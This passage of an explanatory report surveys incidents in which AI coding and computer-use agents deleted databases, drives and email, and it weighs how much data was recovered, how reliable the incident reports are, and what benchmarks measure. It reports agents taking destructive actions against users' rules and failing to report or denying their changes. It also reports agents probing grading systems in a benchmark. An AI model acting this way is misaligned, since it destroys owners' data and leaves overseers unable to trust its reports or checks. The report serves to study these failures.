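| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | A command that matches the live database to the code | None, because the database had no trash | Replit's checkpoints | No |
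| Antigravity, D: drive, November 2025 | `rmdir /s /q` on the whole drive | The Recycle Bin | Most files, on another drive | Partly |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | `terraform destroy` | Automated backups and the final snapshot | A snapshot that only AWS could see | Apparently not |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Bulk Gmail commands | Unclear | Probably the messages, in the trash | Unknown |
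| PocketOS, April 2026 | `volumeDelete` through the API | The 48-hour delay and the volume's backups | A copy that only Railway could restore | No |
| Antigravity, C: drive, July 2026 | `rmdir /s /q` on the whole drive | The Recycle Bin | Most files, in the cloud | Partly |
| Stock options project, September 2026 | A script that followed junctions | Git's stored history | File names | Yes, by the developer's account |
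| Baude's lecture notes, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Dropbox's copies | No |
| A personal project's 22 tables | `prisma migrate diff` | None, because the database had no trash | Most of the content, recovered or rebuilt | Partly |

In all four recoveries, the owner at first had reason to think the data was gone, because the agent had said so or the owner could find no current backup. An article written in the first day or two after a deletion can therefore easily overstate the loss.

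DataTalks.Club was down for about one day and PocketOS for about two. Kaya and colleagues observe that in these two cases and Replit's, instructions didn't stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that the agent couldn't reach. They also write that Railway restored PocketOS's database from its own backups, which Abdelwahab's explanation had left unclear.

The lasting losses fell on individuals, mostly on their own computers, where no provider had a hidden copy to bring back.

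A larger collection contains more permanent losses. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% described permanent harm (23% total and 17% partial). Recovery took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in 31%, for example because Git had a copy. These percentages cover all types of incident, not just deletions. Only 39% of the incidents involved deleting something, while 44% involved overwriting and 17% leaked secrets such as passwords, and a leak can't be undone.

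### How far to trust the reports

Zhong and colleagues found 205 of their 290 reports on GitHub, where developers report bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. People who post there have usually lost something or come close to it. Someone who quickly recovers a deleted file from the trash has little reason to post about it, and nobody counts the deletions that went as intended.

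The reports aren't enough to calculate a rate of harm, because the number of file operations that agents carried out is unknown, as is the number of harmful ones that nobody reported. Zhong and colleagues classed 158 of the reports as confirmed harm, over about two years. That would be one harmful operation in about 6,300 if agents carried out a million file operations in that time, or one in about 6.3 million if they carried out a billion.

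The collection also provides little evidence about how quickly people notice a loss. The user noticed at once in 83% of the reports that covered timing, but people can't report losses they haven't noticed.

Some retellings overstate the losses, including two AI-generated entries in the OECD's incident monitor. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes "significant data loss" and doesn't mention that PocketOS got its data back. *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* calls the loss irreversible, although the photographer had most of the files on another drive.

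The AI Incident Database reproduces press articles, including their mistakes. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) copies an early article that dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday. The article also presents Crane's belief about where Railway kept its backups as fact. The DataTalks.Club entry, *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026), copies a Tom's Hardware article with a headline about two and a half years of records being "nuked in an instant", but according to the article's text, Amazon helped restore them within about a day.

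Researchers can repeat these overstatements too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) states that OpenClaw "purged" Summer Yue's emails, but the agent itself wrote of trashing and archiving them. The distinction between purging and trashing or archiving matters most to anyone trying to work out whether data is recoverable.

A good incident report would give the exact command or call, the account settings, each copy the owner looked for, and the outcome a few weeks later. Grigorev's report comes closest, but it also has gaps.

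### The Challenge Sverige

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. According to the newspaper, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Euronews' *Entire Swedish reality show season lost weeks before premiere* (2026) repeated Aftonbladet's report that hundreds of days of work were gone, but said the claim about AI was disputed.

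The broadcaster, TV4, denied that AI had played any part. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed.

The line under the headline of *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation, but the article says that an agent wiped the season. It also says that in the PocketOS case an agent deleted the code that ran a company. The agent had actually deleted a database, which PocketOS had recovered months before the article appeared.

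TV4's version has better support because it rests on an investigation, while both Priestley and Prada trace the claim about an agent to Aftonbladet alone. But TV4 was investigating its own programme, and Priestley reports the findings without saying who deleted the files or how. Unless more evidence appears, the case doesn't belong in a count of deletions by agents.

In both versions of the disputed deletion, the raw footage survived but the edited series had no usable backup, so the editors had to re-edit it and TV4 moved the launch to 2027. An owner in the same position would have needed a tested backup of the edit to recover it, whoever or whatever deleted it.

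### UniSuper, and whether agents create the gap

People were losing data through these routes long before agents could use them. The 2018 RDS loss that Pavan K described began when a colleague applied the wrong Terraform change. The largest comparable case was in 2024, when Google Cloud deleted systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members. Members couldn't log in to their accounts from 29 April until 15 May, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

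Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion of one of UniSuper's private clouds to a setting that Google staff left blank. They used an internal tool to set up the private cloud, a group of servers reserved for a single customer, in early 2023. The tool filled in the blank setting with a fixed term of one year, which nobody knew it would do. When the year ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud automatically.

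Google notifies customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested. UniSuper had not requested the deletion that affected it, so Google sent no notification. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour delay did not protect PocketOS because it did not apply to the method used to delete the data.

Early reports of the UniSuper deletion were also wrong about which copies survived. Google Cloud later reported that the deletion affected one private cloud in one region. UniSuper's backups in Google's own storage service in that region were untouched and helped with the recovery, along with backup software from another company. The Pragmatic Engineer had written in May 2024 that the deletion reached UniSuper's copies in two Google regions and that only a backup with another company saved the data.

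Google's account is the more credible one because a note above the joint statement that UniSuper (2024) published on 8 May now refers readers to it as a clarification. Google does, however, have an interest in showing that its storage held up. The backups survived because they were in a separate service that the automatic deletion didn't touch. This is weaker separation than keeping them on another company's servers, but it was enough in this case.

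The gap between what people expect to recover and what a command leaves behind therefore existed before agents, but agents probably expose more people to it. The photographer who lost his D: drive wanted to sort pictures into folders, and a law professor updating page numbers would normally do it in a word processor. Neither would likely have typed a deletion command himself. An agent does such jobs through the command line by default, so people who have always worked with a trash end up having files deleted without one.

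Agents also work faster than people and may try several commands when one fails, which gives them more chances to hit an unprotected path. This is inferred from how agents work, as there are no figures on how often people and agents delete the wrong thing when doing the same job.

### What tests of destructive actions measure

Benchmarks avoid some problems of incident reports because researchers set the tasks and count every attempt. But the measured rate of damage depends heavily on how many traps the tasks contain and what the researchers count as damage.

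The database study by Kaya and colleagues measures recoverability most directly. Its main results cover nine database systems and models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers marked certain rows as protected and counted a loss as permanent only if the database's own undo couldn't reverse it. With default settings, agents caused permanent loss in 0% to 15% of trials, depending on the database. The rate ranged from 3% to 17% across models.

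On ClickHouse, agents destroyed protected rows in 68 of 432 trials, or about 16%, but the loss was permanent in only about 4% after the researchers ran ClickHouse's own recovery commands. They ran those commands within seconds, before ClickHouse's short recovery window closed, so an owner who noticed an hour later would have lost more.

Some of the damage followed from the instructions. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default settings, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of those 215 trials used a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. A person given the same instruction might also have deleted it.

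The study also found that after at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent gave no usable report of what it had done, usually because it had used up its allotted turns. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums because the scoring program accepted some misleading reports.

Other tests give very different rates. Kaya and colleagues cite SABER, a benchmark that checks the state of the workspace after a coding agent finishes a task. Every model tested took harmful actions at a rate above 54%, and models with 397 billion parameters did little better than models with 9 billion. "Harmful" covers more than deletion, so the figure doesn't show how often agents destroy data.

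*InfraBench* (2026) gives agents infrastructure to run and repair. Its researchers had action logs for 515 trials and flagged 27 actions as risky. Of these, 22 were attempts to find or probe the grading system, and only three were destructive operations on files. In one of the three, an agent deleted live data from a Cassandra database. In another, an agent wiped a server to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. Three is a minimum, because the researchers kept no complete record of what they had checked and found harmless.

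The agents in *InfraBench* destroyed data they were supposed to repair. The PocketOS agent also deleted a volume to fix a credentials problem. Repair work may be especially risky because deleting something and starting again often makes the error message go away.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests recovery after an agent has caused harm, such as losing or exposing data. Its benchmark, BackBench, contains 50 such scenarios on a Linux desktop. People compare two recovery attempts and choose the better one. This shows which recovery people prefer, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm.

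Waghmare and Sufi classify tools by whether a user can undo what the tool does. They applied an approval rule based partly on these classes to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody had attacked the agent. The rule would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. Classifying actions by reversibility therefore didn't reduce interruptions in this test, although all the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

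None of these tests measures how often an agent permanently deletes an item when it could move the same item to the trash. Kaya and colleagues come closest, but they measure what the database can restore, and SQL has no trash command. It is therefore still unknown how often an agent with full access to a Gmail account would call `messages.delete` when `messages.trash` would be enough, or whether stronger models choose better.

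### What people believe happens to deleted data

Research on beliefs about deletion comes mostly from the study of privacy and is about whether people realise that deleted data may still exist. Someone whose files an agent has removed with `rm` has the opposite problem, because they may want back files that are gone for good. The findings still give some idea of what people expect.

For *I feel stupid I can't delete* (2017), Ramokapane, Rashid and Such interviewed 26 cloud storage users. Many of the users' difficulties with deleting files came from poor information, badly designed controls and an incomplete understanding of how the cloud works. Some didn't understand that deleting a file from a shared folder removes it for everyone. Others thought deletion was permanent, so they could unknowingly leave private files in a deleted-items folder.

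In *If I press delete, it’s gone* (2018), Murillo, Kramm and colleagues had 22 people in Germany draw and explain what happens when they delete something online. Four described only what they could see on the screen, such as a button and a trash bin. The other 18 knew that something also happened on servers, though many were vague about what.

Their expectations depended on the service:

| What participants said | About email | About social media |
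|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps the data | 8 | 4 |
| The data is gone | 3 | 9 |
| It is permanently deleted only after it leaves the trash | 7 | 1 |

These numbers are small, and participants could give more than one answer. Still, people seem to have learned what to expect from the services they use. Email programs have a visible trash and social media sites often don't, which may explain why more people expected a deleted email to survive. An agent that permanently deletes email breaks an expectation that the same people might not have had about a social media post.

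Seven of the 22 participants mentioned extra copies kept for storage or security, but only two in the email discussion and one in the social media discussion thought that providers kept backups to help users recover data. The others who mentioned backups saw them as part of the provider's business. They were mostly right, judging by the experience of customers who have asked a provider for a hidden copy.

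Murillo and colleagues worked for Google and recruited people who regularly deleted things online and read their email in a browser. People who delete less often, or who use only a phone, may think differently.

Earlier studies of cloud storage conflict on whether users know that deleted files remain recoverable. *What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need* (Ramokapane, Such and Rashid, 2022) reviews one study in which most users understood that deleted files stay recoverable for a while, and another in which younger participants believed that deletion was instant and permanent. *ExD* (2023), which also surveys the field, concludes that users generally don't realise that an ordinary deletion leaves data behind.

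Ramokapane and colleagues asked 20 people, in four groups, to sort 26 kinds of data and choose how they would want to delete them. Preferences varied with the kind of file, its importance and the reason for deleting it. People sometimes want a file gone at once, and sometimes want to be able to recover it for longer than the service allows. A single retention window can't suit both, and if a user tells an agent only to "delete the old files", the instruction doesn't specify which they want.

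These studies suggest that many people know about the trash in services where they see one, but that few clearly understand how it works behind the interface. They don't establish that most people expect everything they delete to be recoverable, and they concern deletions that people make themselves, not deletions by AI agents.

### What people expect of agents, and whether an undo makes them careless

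No published study appears to have asked people what they think happens to a file or an email when an agent deletes it. The closest evidence is about the limits people believe they have set on agents. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public GitHub reports about three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In each episode, an agent's action or a change in its controls went against what the user expected.

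Only three of the 30 episodes involved a real safeguard that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. One user of Gemini CLI had written rules against deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in Git, and had checked that 14 such rules were active. The agent still deleted a branch twice, and the user restored it from a remote copy. In another 17 episodes, the safeguard existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. The remaining 10 included cases in which users treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it. One of these users had told the agent to delete only old files and to show a list first, but lost thousands of current notes.

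In 16 of the 17 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after the damage, and none of the reports describes a user noticing it before the action began. Yan chose well-documented episodes and warns that the counts don't show how common each kind of failure is. Still, the episodes resemble the problem with deletion, where an owner who sees a trash folder in the graphical interface has no way to see that it doesn't cover files deleted from the terminal.

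There also appears to be no study of whether people check an agent less carefully when they expect to be able to undo its work. This would be a natural reaction, and a reasonable one when a deletion is easy to reverse, since checking every item first would waste time. It is dangerous when the user expects deleted items to go to the trash but the agent's call bypasses it.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) offers indirect support. Students in the study used a general-purpose agent and cared more about whether an action could be reversed than about how much was at stake. If people want more control over actions they can't undo, they will presumably accept less control over actions they believe they can undo. The students were unusually comfortable with technology and worked with made-up documents, and the study didn't test what happens when someone wrongly believes an action is reversible.

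*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people about five kinds of agent failure, what they did to recover, and how willing they would be to delegate similar tasks again. Its questions concern caution after a failure, so the answers can't show whether people had been less careful beforehand because they expected to be able to undo the agent's actions.

Incident reports can't settle the question either, because people have other reasons to stop checking. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. They think people turn it on mainly because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in one session. Grigorev stayed calm at first because he believed he had nightly backups, but he hasn't said that this belief made him less careful beforehand.

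An experiment could separate these causes by giving two groups the same agent and files, telling only one group that deletions go to the trash, and comparing how many wrong deletions each group approves.
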